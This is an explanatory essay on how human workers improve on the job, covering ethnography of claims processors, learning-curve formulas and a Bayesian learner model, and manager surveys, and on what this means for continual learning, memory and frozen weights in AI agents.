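# How human workers learn on the job and what that implies for AI learning

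## What learning on the job means for a person and for an AI model

Learning on the job is lasting improvement at a task that comes from doing the work rather than from training beforehand. A new employee handles real cases, gets some of them wrong, gets feedback, watches colleagues, and after some months works faster and needs less help. How much people improve, and how quickly, varies greatly between jobs. Economists, psychologists and ethnographers have all studied this.

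Learning on the job has recently become part of the debate about artificial intelligence. In June 2025 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel wrote in an essay that nobody can coach a language model the way a manager coaches an employee, and complained that users are stuck with whatever abilities the model comes with (Patel, 2025). Well-known AI researchers disagreed about how hard this would be to fix, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* followed the dispute into early 2026.

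### A claims processor's first year

*Toward a theory of cultural transparency* (Wenger, 1990) describes in unusual detail how newcomers learn one ordinary job. As a doctoral student, Etienne Wenger took the training classes at a large American health insurer, which he calls Alinsu, and then processed claims there himself. A claims processor reads a medical bill, works out what the patient's insurance plan pays for that treatment on that date, and enters the result in a computer system. Wenger found the work complicated, though managers at the corporate office described it as an assembly line. A large portion of the claims were irregular in some way, and the rules, the plans and medical practice kept changing.

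New recruits began with an eight-week class, but most of it was already learning on the job. They spent most of the first week on definitions and computer exercises. After that they mainly processed live patient claims, with one to three lectures a week. For the first six weeks, instructors controlled the difficulty by picking claims that matched what the trainees had covered so far. In the last two weeks, trainees got the same mix as everyone else. To catch mistakes, reviewers checked every trainee claim that led to a payment before any money went out.

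The trainees then moved to desks among the experienced processors, where they could remain trainees for up to a year. Speed changed most visibly, with daily quotas ranging from under 30 claims for a trainee to over 60 for an experienced processor. The range of work also widened. One processor recalled going on the phones after four months and being "scared to death". The office also raised the amount a processor could pay out without review. In class, trainees had an instructor in the room to answer questions. On the floor, each had a back-up trainer, an experienced colleague who answered questions and sometimes sat with them through a hard claim, but who was less readily available than the instructor. Experienced processors seldom used back-up trainers, partly because they had their own circle of people to ask.

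These changes had several causes. Repetition made people quicker. They also learned from mistakes. When a reviewer "voided" a claim, the processor had to redo it, and Wenger noticed that people rarely forgot a substantial point that had led to a void. Some of the change was only permission, since the employer decides when to raise a processor's payment limit. The doubled quota was a target that many recruits never reached, so it does not measure how much a typical recruit improved. The experienced processors were also the ones who had stayed. Six months after one class of eleven, two were left, which the office manager admitted was unusual even for a place with high turnover.

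Looking back on the same fieldwork, Wenger (2023) concluded in *Communities of practice* that processors' ability to learn and do the job depended much more on their informal community of colleagues than on the company's official procedures. This is one observer's judgement of one office, and he had no measure that would separate the two influences. But it fits his observation that trainees found the move to the floor very difficult. He suspected that many quit because they had lost the classmates they used to ask and had not yet found anyone to replace them.

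### Three kinds of job knowledge

If an experienced processor outperforms a new one, at least three things could explain it, and a count of years worked doesn't distinguish between them.

One is general ability, which includes reading carefully, doing arithmetic, concentrating, and catching on quickly. Alinsu required no prior experience, and for many recruits this was their first or second full-time job after high school, so they brought little else to the job.

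Another is knowledge of the occupation. A processor has to know what a deductible is and how surgeons bill for several operations at once, and this knowledge remains useful at any health insurer.

The rest is knowledge of the particular employer: its systems, people, customers and standards. Alinsu ran separate training classes for its two types of insurance because they used different computer systems, although the concepts overlapped heavily. One Alinsu processor had a friend who did the same job at another insurer and kept the actual legal contracts at her desk. People at Alinsu worked from summaries written by a technician in the office, so the two women needed to know different things.

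Researchers usually study this division by measuring time. Tenure is time spent in the present job at the present employer, and prior experience is time spent earlier in the same kind of work somewhere else. In *How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience*, Caplin, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked managers at Danish firms how long a new hire with no relevant experience would need before further tenure brought no meaningful gain. They then asked the same about hires who had already spent some years in similar work. In jobs that take many years to master, each of the first one or two years of prior experience saved about a year of tenure, and later years saved less. In jobs that people master quickly, prior experience was a poor substitute for tenure. These are managers' estimates about hypothetical hires, so they could be wrong about actual output, but managers do see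 many people learn the job.

Prior experience can even make people worse at a new job. Dokko, Wilk and Rothbard (2008), in *Unpacking Prior Experience*, studied the call centres of a large American property and casualty insurer. The data covered 771 employees and applicants at two centres, according to Ohio State University's *Previous work experience not always a positive for a new job*. The researchers measured work history separately from knowledge and skill. People with more related experience had more of the relevant knowledge and skill, which improved their performance. But among people with equal knowledge and skill, those with more related experience performed worse. Dokko and colleagues attributed this to habits and assumptions carried over from previous employers. One manager told them about a claims adjuster hired from another insurer. When a customer complained that an appraiser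 was late, the adjuster gave the customer the appraiser's phone number. The manager thought the adjuster should have made the angry call himself. The adjuster either hadn't learned what this company considered good service or was still following another company's standard, and nothing in the story suggests that he was ignorant of claims work.

### Learning signals

To improve, a learner needs some information about how to do better next time. Any such information is a learning signal. Four kinds will come up repeatedly:

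- An outcome verdict says only whether a finished piece of work succeeded or failed.
- A correction shows what the learner should have done instead.
- A demonstration is a more skilled worker's performance, watched or recorded, from which the learner can copy.
- An explanation gives the reason why one way of doing the work is right and another is wrong.

The first two have exact counterparts in work on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating software. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) treats the verdict as a single bit of information, such as a customer's confirmation that a problem has gone away. The correction is the full sequence of right actions, which the agent receives once, after it has failed. The correction contains much more information, because after a bare verdict of failure on a twenty-step task, the learner still has to guess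 which step went wrong.

Workers who are told the right action may still not know how to handle the next case. When Alinsu's processors referred a difficult claim to the technical unit, a technician usually sent back instructions on what to do but no explanation, and the quotas left processors no time to find out how the technician had decided. One of them complained to Wenger that people who cannot follow a case through will go on making mistakes.

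### How developers make a language model, and what stays fixed

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It contains a very large network of simple units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that controls how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next piece of text in an enormous collection. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the real continuation more likely. In this stage the model acquires grammar, facts, and much of what books and websites contain about law, accounting or insurance. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.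 The score may come from people's ratings of the answers or from an automatic check, such as a known solution to a mathematics problem or tests that a piece of code must pass.

After the company releases the model, its weights normally stay fixed. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change them, as Transformer points out. This is partly a precaution, because if every conversation changed the weights, hostile users could teach the model to be abusive, and well-meaning ones could gradually erase its earlier training. Training a model on new material can destroy abilities it already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, which researchers first described in 1989. Developers reduce the damage by mixing old material in with the new. Tablan and colleagues write that each update also requires training equipment and a new round of evaluation and safety checks, which costs too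 much for many organisations.

A model's input does change during use. Its context window is the text and other input it can take into account at one time, such as the user's instructions, the conversation so far and any supplied documents. By early 2026, several models had windows of one to two million tokens (words or parts of words). Information in the window can improve a model's performance without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Patel described an example from drafting an essay with a model, passage by passage. The first few paragraphs it suggested were bad, so he rewrote them and showed it the result. After that, its suggestions could be good, but when the session ended, the model lost what it had picked up about his taste.

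External memory carries some of this across sessions. Notes or records are kept outside the model, and the surrounding software fetches them into the context window when they seem relevant. A chatbot that appears to remember a user generally relies on these records. Transformer compares this to the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

Set against the three kinds of job knowledge, a newly released model makes an odd recruit. It arrives with general ability and a wide knowledge of occupations. It knows next to nothing about a particular employer, whose internal documents and habits were mostly never in the training text. In that respect it is closer to the adjuster from a rival insurer than to the school leaver in Wenger's class. But the adjuster builds up tenure by turning up each day. An agent with frozen weights and no external memory can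 solve a difficult request today and, as Tablan and colleagues put it, start from zero when the same request comes in tomorrow. (They work for a company that builds a memory system for agents, so they have an interest in the point. It is true all the same.)

### Continual learning, and why remembering is not enough

Continual learning, in an AI system, means persistent updates during use that leave the system better at later work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents on sequences of professional assignments, gives a formal version:

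(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

θ stands for the model's weights, and s for everything the system retains outside them, such as notes and saved procedures. The letter e stands for the experience available at step n, including any feedback. U is the rule that produces the new θ and s from the old ones and e. It may change either or both. If the weights are frozen, whatever the system learns has to go into s. Under the definition, the system should also keep the useful abilities it already had.

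Learning here means any change that improves later work, wherever the improvement is stored, so it can include changes to s. Some people use the word more narrowly. Transformer reserves it for changes to the weights, and on that usage a model with good notes has learned nothing. The broader usage suits a comparison with people better. Alinsu's instructors gave trainees a small binder of memos and told them it would be their bible, and we would still say that a processor who got better with the binder's help had learned.

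This test is demanding because a system can retain a great deal without getting better at anything. Many evaluations of AI memory check only retention, by giving a model a long history of conversations and then asking questions about it. *Continual Learning Exam* argues that such tests don't measure whether the retained knowledge helps with the next task. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) makes the same criticism and adds that retrieving stored text does not guarantee better behaviour.

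A customer-service test set in a simulated bank gives some idea of the gap. The agent has to find the bank's rules among roughly 700 policy documents while dealing with a customer, and it succeeds only if the bank's records end up exactly right. According to Tablan and colleagues, leading models had published success rates of around 25 per cent in mid-2026. When the testers gave the models the critical documents for each task, the best still reached only about 40 per cent. On those rough figures, perfect lookup would remove about a fifth of the failures, though newer models may well do better. The remaining failures cannot come from missing documents. In those cases, the agent failed to apply a rule it had been given or took the wrong action at the wrong moment. A claims processor has the same problem if she can recite a memo but can't yet spot which claims it applies to fast enough to meet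 her quota.

Stored experience can also do harm. In experiments reported in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents repeatedly condensed their past work into general lessons. In the clearest case, an agent became worse at the same problems it had drawn those lessons from. The models grouped episodes that did not belong together and made narrow lessons too general. Each rewrite of the lessons started from the previous one, so small errors accumulated.

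## The shape of individual learning curves and a model that explains it

In the 1890s the American psychologists William Bryan and Noble Harter measured how telegraph operators got better at sending and receiving Morse code. In *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*, the economists Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995) trace the formal study of the learning curve to this work. They report that after ten months the operators were four or five times as productive as in their first month.

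Productivity at receiving messages grew until the sixteenth week, stayed flat until the twenty-fourth, and then doubled over the next sixteen weeks. Bryan and Harter thought the operators were acquiring a hierarchy of habits. As *Digraph Frequency Effects in Skilled Typing* summarises their view, a learner handles single dots and dashes at first, then whole letters, and finally words and phrases as units. On that account, an operator whose speed has stalled may still be learning to recognise letters without thinking about them, and he gets faster only once he can listen for words.

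### The power law of practice and the exponential alternative

Most learning curves are smoother than this. Early attempts bring large gains and later ones bring less and less. Psychologists have usually recorded the time a person needs for each attempt, and two formulas compete to describe how that time falls with practice:

Power law: RT = a + b·t^(−c)

Exponential: RT = a + b·e^(−ct)

RT is the response time and t is the number of attempts so far. In both formulas, a is the time the learner would eventually reach, b sets how much the learner can improve, and c sets the speed of learning.

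The two curves differ in how quickly the remaining gap closes. On an exponential curve, each attempt closes the same fraction of it, so if ten attempts halve the gap, ten more halve it again. On a power-law curve, the fraction keeps shrinking. With c = 1, going from 10 attempts to 20 halves the gap, but the next halving takes until attempt 40 and the one after that until attempt 80. A veteran on a power-law curve is therefore still improving, very slowly, long after one on an exponential curve has practically stopped.

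Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom argued for the power law in 1981, using practice data from a wide variety of tasks. For years afterwards, psychologists treated it as a law that any theory of skill had to reproduce. But much of the evidence consisted of averages over many people. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) analyzed individual learners, found that an exponential curve fit their data better than a power law did, and showed that averaging exponential curves can produce what looks like a power law.

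Two invented learners show how this happens. One closes half of her remaining gap at every attempt, and the other closes a tenth of his, so both curves are exactly exponential. If they start with equal gaps, their average gap shrinks by 30 per cent at the first attempt, 12 per cent at the sixth and 10 per cent at the eleventh. The average improvement slows even though neither learner's rate changes, because the fast learner soon has almost nothing left to gain and nearly all the later improvement comes from the slow one.

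Real trainees show a similar effect. In *Dominant hand, non-dominant hand, or both?*, a study of training for keyhole surgery, participants repeated a hand-eye coordination exercise 69 times. A single exponential fitted most individual curves, but a combination of a fast and a slow exponential fitted the group curves better.

The plain exponential has problems too. In *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018), Evans, Brown and colleagues agree that averaging produced the apparent power law, but they point out that both formulas assume steadily diminishing gains from the first attempt, whereas some people improve slowly at first and then faster. In a clear majority of the types of experiment they covered, the results favoured a "delayed" exponential, which allows for a slow start. However, *Automated discovery of symbolic laws governing skill acquisition from naturally occurring data* (2024) found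 in records from the brain-training service Lumosity that the power law fitted well for attention, language, mathematics and reasoning, while the exponential was better for flexibility and memory. So it would be rash to infer much about a job from the formula that best fits its curve.

*Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning* (2022) also gives reason to expect more than one shape. It derives both the exponential and the power law from a single rule, under which people learn in proportion to how far a task exceeds their present skill and learn nothing if the task is too easy. The curve is exponential if learning slows only because skill is catching up with the task, and a power law if learning also slows as time passes.

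*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) attributes the curve's shape mainly to the job rather than the learner. It argues that a job in which every case is much like the last produces an exponential, while a job with a long tail of rare situations produces a power law. A claims processor sees a routine office visit every day and masters it within weeks, but an odd combination of surgical bills may reach her only twice a year. Her overall curve is the sum of these fast and slow curves, which combine much as they did for the two invented learners, but within one person. Some evidence for this account comes from the learning machines of the 1950s and 1960s. Their curves had the same general form as those of animals and telegraph operators, so human physiology can't be the explanation.

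### A model of an ideal learner

Jovanovic and Nyarko wanted to derive the learning curve from what a worker knows. The worker in their model makes the best possible use of all information, so if she learns slowly, it must be because of the job.

Each time she does the job, she chooses an action z. For that occasion there is a best action y, which she doesn't know when she chooses. Her efficiency is

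q = A[1 − (y − z)²]

where A is the most she could produce under ideal conditions. Small mistakes cost little and large ones cost a lot. In one of the paper's examples, z is the speed at which someone runs a production line, and y is the speed that would have been best that day.

The best action varies around an average, m:

y = m + w

The term w is noise, meaning whatever makes today different from a typical day, such as absent staff or an odd batch of raw material. For a surgeon, m would be the best way on average to perform an operation, and w would reflect the peculiarities of the patient. The worker knows the variance of the noise, s_w², but she doesn't know m. The variance s_0² measures her initial uncertainty about m.

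After each attempt she finds out what y was. Simply repeating it next time would be a mistake, since part of it was noise, but as she sees more cases she can estimate m more accurately. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives her remaining uncertainty after T repetitions:

x_T = s_w² s_0² / (s_w² + T s_0²)

The formula is easier to read as a reciprocal, 1/x_T = 1/s_0² + T/s_w². Each repetition makes her knowledge more precise by the same amount, 1/s_w², which is small in a noisy job.

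Her best choice is always her current estimate of m, and her expected efficiency is then

A(1 − x_T − s_w²)

The loss x_T comes from not knowing m and shrinks with practice. The other loss, s_w², comes from noise and never goes away, so her ceiling is A(1 − s_w²). Without noise, she would learn m from a single attempt.

According to Jovanovic and Nyarko, nobody simply tells the worker m because a manual can cover only some features of a technology. She has to infer the others, which depend on the particular materials, workspace and product.

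This version of the model learns too fast. A farmer may need years to master a new method, but he gets only one piece of information per harvest. A surgeon may operate several times a week and still be improving after more than a hundred operations. Jovanovic and Nyarko therefore let a job consist of N separate tasks, each with its own unknown average, and multiplied the results together. Expected efficiency becomes

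A(1 − x_T − s_w²)^N

The model multiplies performance across tasks, so a mistake on one task can spoil the whole result. A processor who gets the patient and the plan right but the date of treatment wrong still gets the claim wrong.

### A worked example

Let A = 1, s_0² = 0.5 and s_w² = 0.05. Before any practice, a worker with one task has an expected efficiency of 0.45, and the ceiling is 0.95. A single repetition cuts her uncertainty from 0.5 to about 0.045 and raises her expected efficiency to about 95 per cent of the ceiling.

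With ten such tasks, she is at about 95 per cent on each after one repetition, but the product of the ten is only 61 per cent. She needs ten repetitions to bring the whole job to 95 per cent. The table shows her expected efficiency on each job as a share of the ceiling, and includes a version with five times as much noise (s_w² = 0.25).

| Repetitions | One task | Ten tasks | One task, noisier | Ten tasks, noisier |
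|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | under 0.1% | 33% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 95% | 61% | 78% | 8% |
| 2 | 97% | 78% | 87% | 24% |
| 5 | 99% | 90% | 94% | 54% |
| 10 | 99% | 95% | 97% | 72% |

In the noisier job with ten tasks, the ideal learner reaches 95 per cent only after about 65 repetitions, even though she forgets nothing and wastes nothing. Complexity and noise are enough to make her slow, so a long learning period is not in itself evidence that people learn badly.

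The last column also shows a slow start, with the first repetition adding only 8 percentage points and the second adding 16. Getting better at one task brings little benefit while the other nine are still going wrong. Jovanovic and Nyarko thought such slow starts were rare in practice. Later evidence for a delayed exponential suggests that they are more common in individuals than averaged data had indicated, although that evidence comes from response times rather than output at work.

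The model needs one more change to produce a plateau like the telegraph operators'. If a job is the sum of an easy task and a complicated one, performance rises while the worker masters the easy task, levels off, and rises again when she starts to get the complicated one right. Unlike in Bryan and Harter's explanation, neither skill depends on the other, but the curve is compatible with both explanations.

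Jovanovic and Nyarko also tried to slow the learner down by making the noise persist from one repetition to the next. To their surprise, her performance improved just as quickly. She takes longer to learn m, but yesterday's deviation helps her predict today's.

Colleagues can speed up a worker's learning. If hearing about a coworker's case teaches her half as much as handling it herself, a worker with four colleagues who share everything gets the equivalent of three cases for each one she does. Jovanovic and Nyarko built this effect into their model as an assumption and did not measure how much workers actually tell each other.

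Luck also affects output. If equally able people start the same job together but don't share what they learn, some will happen to see misleading cases early on and for a while choose worse actions than the others. Differences in output therefore widen at first and then narrow, but they don't vanish, because everyone still faces noise. With the numbers in the first example, noise alone makes the output of fully trained workers vary by about 7 per cent of the average on one task, and by about 24 per cent on ten.

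### Fits to twelve sets of data

Jovanovic and Nyarko fitted the model to twelve learning curves that other researchers had published. The gain below is the ratio of the highest performance (or the last, for angioplasty) to the first. The halfway point is when learners had made half their total improvement. For flight control and angioplasty, this point is a rough reading of the raw averages, because the paper gives no estimate.

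| Activity | Gain | Halfway point | Fitted N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Electric assembly, four groups | 1.1 to 1.8 times | about two weeks or less | 1 to 17 |
| Munitions work in the First World War, four groups | 1.4 to 2.1 times | about two weeks or less | 3 to 19 |
| Simulated flight control | 4.8 times | about 4 five-minute trials | 6 |
| A new steel-finishing process | 2.9 times | 8 months | 43 |
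| Coronary angioplasty | 1.3 times | about 50 operations | 50 |
| Insurance sales | 111 times | about a year | 97 |

Jovanovic and Nyarko compared ten of these curves, leaving out flight control and angioplasty, and concluded that activities with larger gains tend to take longer to learn, be more complex, and produce wider differences between learners. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Insurance and steel are far from the other eight on every measure, so they largely determine the pattern. The steel curve also measures a whole plant's output, and the plant's equipment and management could have improved along with its workers. Jovanovic and Nyarko calculated the differences between learners from the fitted noise and the fitted N rather than observing them, and in the model a larger N automatically widens those differences.

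The 111-fold gain in insurance also needs careful interpretation. The 319 agents' average sales rose from 1,688 in their first quarter to 187,461 in their sixth, then fluctuated between about 82,000 and 164,000 per quarter in the third year. The starting figure is tiny because newcomers have hardly closed any sales, which may partly reflect the time it takes to find customers. The model accounts for only 56 per cent of the variation in this curve.

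Angioplasty, in which a doctor widens a narrowed artery of the heart, is the most instructive case. The data cover about 3,100 operations at 105 centres between 1977 and 1981, when the technique was new to the doctors. An operation counted as a failure if the patient then needed bypass surgery or suffered certain other complications during the hospital stay. Doctors succeeded in 56 per cent of their first two operations, in 65 per cent around their 65th, and in 72 to 78 per cent after their 135th. The basic model explained only 31 per cent of the variation, because its surgeon learned too quickly and then stopped improving. When Jovanovic and Nyarko added an easy task to a complicated one with N = 50, the model explained 96 per cent. The easy task explains why even beginners succeeded about half the time.

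Some of the improvement may have come from better equipment, such as a smaller catheter that arrived in 1981. Jovanovic and Nyarko also note that a success rate ignores speed. *Learning curve of distal transradial access for coronary intervention* (2026) recorded both over 150 consecutive cases by one operator, who was learning to reach the heart's arteries through a puncture near the base of the thumb. The operator's success rate levelled off after about 75 cases, but the puncture kept getting quicker until about the hundredth, so the point at which a surgeon has "learned" an operation depends on the measure used.

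The model closely fits the curves for most of the other activities, but this is less impressive than it looks because each factory curve has only six to nine points and the model has four adjustable numbers. The fitted curves also tend to rise too fast at first and too slowly later. One possible reason is that the remaining gap in the one-task model eventually shrinks as a power law, in proportion to 1/T, whereas the workers' learning may have been closer to exponential.

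The fitted N is not a reliable measure of how complicated a job is. Western Electric's engineers thought the work at plant C, mainly assembling computer switches, was the most complex in the sample, but the fitted N was highest for plant B, which mainly assembled telephone handsets. The flight-control experiment is stronger evidence of the problem. Its 115 students had to make at least seven decisions to land a plane, so the fitted value of 6 looked about right. But when Jovanovic and Nyarko also required the model to match the actual spread between students, N rose to 77, while the fit to the average curve hardly changed. The same curve can come from a few tasks that the learner knows little about or from many that she half understands.

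Only the flight control and insurance data include the spread between people, and they only weakly support the prediction that it rises and then falls. Among the flight control students, the standard deviation rose from 7 planes to about 12 in the first six trials and then stayed close to 11. Among the insurance agents, it rose until the sixth quarter and then fell, but it was highest in the twelfth. Relative to average output, differences in both groups mostly shrank with experience.

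### What the model leaves out

The worker in the model gets exceptionally good feedback. After every attempt, she sees what the best action would have been for each separate task. Jovanovic and Nyarko compare this to inspecting a finished car's steering, brakes and tyres one by one. If she saw only her efficiency score on a single task, she could work out how far off she had been but not in which direction. Many workers get even less feedback than that, only one judgement on the whole job, so the model probably understates how long they need to learn.

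She also never has to experiment, because she finds out what the best action was, whatever she chose. But an insurance agent who always uses the same sales pitch never learns how a different one would have gone.

The economist Zvi Griliches, who commented on the paper when it came out, objected that much of learning is not a search for an unknown target. In training, he wrote, people know what they want to achieve, but getting there takes "teaching, practice, and talent". Jovanovic and Nyarko partly agree. They consider the model a natural description of learning a code or recognising patterns, but think a labourer who gets fitter and stronger through the work only behaves as if he were gathering information.

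The model also leaves out motivation. In the published discussion of Jovanovic and Nyarko's paper, John Pencavel pointed out that workers are known to form informal "cartels" that punish colleagues for working too hard. A flat curve in such a workplace might mean that people have stopped trying to produce more, even if they know how. Pencavel also described a clothing factory in Hawaii where managers seated experienced workers next to new ones to teach them. New designs came in every few months, and managers gave them to the most adaptable workers and kept poor learners on the old ones. A worker's learning curve there depended partly on who sat next to her and which designs the managers gave her.

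Finally, the model describes one fixed activity until there is nothing left to learn, but jobs change. Griliches observed that people who have learned one thing usually move on to another, so their overall progress need not level off even though each curve does. Kathryn Shaw, who had studied the steel industry, described a series of curves. A plant first gets a new production line running with one shift and one product, then adds shifts, then more products, and only then fine-tunes how the workers run it.

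## How long it takes to become proficient in different jobs

An employer may call a new hire proficient when she first does something useful, when her output is worth what she costs to employ, when she performs as well as the average colleague, or when more time in the job would no longer improve her work. The same person can reach these points many months apart.

In an invented example, an experienced employee produces 130 units of value a month and costs her employer 100 in pay and overheads. A new colleague costs the same but produces 60 in her first month, then 10 more each month until she also reaches 130. Colleagues spend time worth 30 helping her in the first month, 20 in the second and 10 in the third. The average person in the office, where some others are also fairly new, produces 120.

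The new employee does useful work in her first week. Her output first covers her cost in month five, she catches up with the average colleague in month seven, and she stops improving in month eight. The employer doesn't recover the 160 it lost on her in the first four months until month twelve. Month five and month twelve are both reasonable answers to when she became "net productive".

The month in which she covers her cost also depends on what her work is worth. If everyone's output sold for 50% more, she would cover her cost in month three, but she would learn no faster and would still stop improving in month eight.

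### What Danish managers estimate

The broadest evidence on when people stop improving comes from Caplin and colleagues' survey of Danish managers. In November 2020 a survey agency invited 15,000 of the country's 44,000 private firms with at least five employees, and 2,747 (18.3 per cent) completed the questionnaire. The researchers weighted the answers to match the full population of firms by industry and size. Participating firms were somewhat older than the others, and their employees had been there longer (5.3 years on average, against 4.5).

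Each manager named the firm's most common occupation among employees aged 35 or over, then imagined hiring someone at least that old with no experience in the occupation or the industry. The manager judged whether, after one year, this person would be close to maximum productivity or would have substantially more to gain from staying. Managers who chose the second answer considered the same question for five years and, if necessary, for ten, and then gave a number of years.

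Almost half of the firms (48.5 per cent) said one year was enough for a beginner to become proficient. Another 13.9 per cent said two years, 27.4 per cent said three or four, and 10.2 per cent said five or more. The average was 2.2 years.

One year was also the shortest answer managers could give, according to the questionnaire reprinted in Caplin and colleagues' February 2026 appendix. A manager who thought one month was enough would have given the same answer as one who thought it took twelve months. One year is therefore an upper limit for almost half the firms, and the true average must be below 2.2 years.

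Workers took longest to become proficient in jobs that require a high level of knowledge, at 2.9 years on average, and least long in unskilled manual work, at 1.5 years. But these broad occupation groups explain only about 6 per cent of the variation between firms. The time can differ by years between two firms that employ the same broad kind of worker, perhaps because one has simpler products or better instructions.

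The survey counts firms rather than workers, and about half of Danish firms have fewer than ten employees. A firm's most common job is rarely its most specialised one, so we can learn little from the results about surgeons or air traffic controllers. The figure for management (2.3 years) is less reliable still, because official records confirmed management as the most common occupation in only 4 per cent of the firms that named it, compared with 61 per cent for skilled manual work. The managers' answers about pay closely matched official records, but nobody can check their answers about learning in the same way because no register of productivity exists.

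Americans who were asked how long it takes to become fully trained and qualified for their job gave shorter times. Caplin and colleagues cite a 1989 analysis of a long-running household survey, in which more than 80 per cent of employees said it took a year or less. They warn against comparing the two sets of answers directly, since an employee can be fully qualified long before she stops improving.

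The Danish managers also estimated how much time earlier experience would save. In jobs that take a complete beginner five years or more (5.9 on average), a hire with one or two years of relevant experience would need 4.1 years. A hire with three or four years of experience would need 2.7 years, and one with ten or more would need 1.1. Those 1.1 years are probably a fair measure of how long it takes to learn what only that employer can teach.

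In the jobs where a beginner needs one year, even someone with a decade of relevant experience would need half a year on average. This average is imprecise because managers could answer only in whole years, and about as many said "one more year" as said "none". The questionnaire also rejected any answer in which more experience meant a longer learning time, so managers could not report a case like Dokko and colleagues' claims adjuster, who brought habits from a rival insurer.

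### Output in factories and fields

Few employers measure each worker's output closely enough to see when improvement stops. *Productivity Changes without Formal Training* (Weiss 1994) uses such records for about 2,000 new workers at three plants of a large telecommunications manufacturer. Jovanovic and Nyarko apparently fitted their Western Electric curves to data from the same groups, so the two analyses are not independent evidence.

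The company's engineers expected people to need between 1 and 36 weeks to learn their jobs, depending on the work. From the first month to the second, the typical worker's output rose by between 11 and 45 per cent, depending on the plant and the year. Some of this rise was not learning, because almost everyone spent part of the first month watching other people work. From the fifth month to the sixth, the typical gain was 1 per cent or less at every plant. Later records from two plants show no further rise. Weiss had no records from the third plant after the sixth month, and extrapolated.

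Slow starters took longer to become proficient. At one plant, workers who were in the bottom quarter in their first month were still improving in their sixth, when they produced 5 per cent more on average than in their fifth.

The company's pay scheme complicates this result. New workers earned a piece rate (a fixed sum per item) until they had worked for a full calendar month at 82.5 per cent of an experienced worker's expected output. They then joined a group of about 125 people and earned according to its output. Almost everyone had switched by the third or fourth month, so improvement faded at about the time workers lost nearly all their financial reason to go faster. Weiss also suspected peer pressure of the kind Pencavel described, so the flat curves do not prove that his workers had nothing left to learn.

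Evidence from a farm that grew both blueberries and grapes suggests that pay affects how much workers improve. Pickers of both crops received a fixed wage up to a daily target and a piece rate beyond it, but only blueberry pickers also got a bonus for reaching the target. Graff Zivin, Kahn and Neidell (2019), in *Incentivizing Learning-By-Doing*, found that a blueberry picker's chance of reaching the target rose by 15 percentage points over the first ten days, while grape pickers hardly improved. The rise for blueberry pickers was an 80 per cent increase, which implies that their chance went from about 19 to 34 per cent.

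The crop could explain the difference, since every blueberry picker had the bonus and no grape picker did. The difference probably did not arise because better workers chose blueberries, since people who picked both crops showed much the same pattern in each crop as other pickers did. Most blueberry pickers were still missing the target on day ten, so they had not mastered the job by then.

Car windshield installers kept improving for longer. In *Tenure and Output*, Kathryn Shaw and Edward Lazear (2008) found that installers produced 53 per cent more after a year in the job than at the start, with output rising very steeply in the first eight months.

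### Who stays and who leaves

Average output can rise with tenure even if nobody learns anything. Suppose an employer hires ten people. Five always produce 8 units an hour and five always produce 12, so the average is 10. If four of the slow workers and one of the fast ones leave during the year, the remaining workers average 11.2. An observer who compares them with a similar group of beginners will see what looks like a 12 per cent gain from experience.

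Survivor bias affects any comparison of veterans with newcomers. Weiss found that most of the people who quit the plants he studied had started with relatively low output, but the very best starters were also more likely to quit than those who were merely good. In a workplace that loses its best people to promotion or to competitors, the bias could have the opposite effect and hide real learning.

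Many workers leave a job within a few years of starting it. Among Danish employees aged 35 to 54, Caplin and colleagues estimate that the separation rate in the first year ranges from 24 per cent in management to 42 per cent in unskilled manual work. For jobs that require a high level of knowledge, their rates imply that only about half of new hires remain after three years, which is roughly how long managers think a beginner needs to reach maximum productivity.

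Researchers can remove most of the problem by following the same people over time, as Weiss did when he calculated each worker's change from one month to the next. But if people quit because they expect not to improve, the results will still be biased, because those who stay will have steeper learning curves than those who left would have had.

Pay is a poor substitute for measured output. Theodoropoulos and Singleton (2026), in *Returns to Tenure*, show that estimates of how much pay rises with tenure vary widely with the data and the method, and warn against treating these estimates as the value of skills learned at one firm. Caplin and colleagues estimate that tenure raises productivity two to three times as fast as it raises pay.

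### Teachers and the problem of late improvement

Following the same person over time makes it hard to separate the effect of experience from the effect of other changes, a problem that researchers have studied in detail for teachers. By the time a teacher has gained another year of experience, the curriculum or the test may also have changed. If her pupils' results differ from the year before, those results alone can't show whether her experience or the other changes made the difference.

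Some researchers get around this by assuming that teachers stop improving after a certain number of years. *Returns to teacher experience* notes that an influential 2004 analysis did so. These researchers attribute any later change in veterans' results to the calendar year and subtract it from everyone's results. If veterans are still improving, this method hides their gains and understates beginners' gains. For example, if veterans improve by 1 point a year and beginners by 4, the researchers will subtract the veterans' 1 point from both groups and report a gain of 3 for beginners and none for veterans.

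Another approach uses teachers who temporarily leave the profession, because calendar time passes during the break without adding to their teaching experience. The Shanker Institute's *Recent Evidence On Teacher Experience And Productivity* explains that these teachers may not be typical and that the break itself may affect how they improve.

Papay and Kraft (2015), in *Productivity returns to experience in the teacher labor market*, proposed a method that uses data on all teachers. They confirmed that teachers improve rapidly early in their careers and found that they keep improving after the first five years, with gains late in the career as well, particularly in mathematics. This conclusion still depends on assumptions about how to separate experience from calendar time, but not on the assumption that veterans have stopped learning.

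Test scores measure only part of what teachers do. Kraft, Papay and Chi (2019), in *Teacher Skill Development*, used principals' ratings of the same teachers over successive years and again found large and rapid improvement on average. The ratings cover teachers whose subjects have no standardized tests, but principals may rate experienced teachers higher partly because they expect them to be better.

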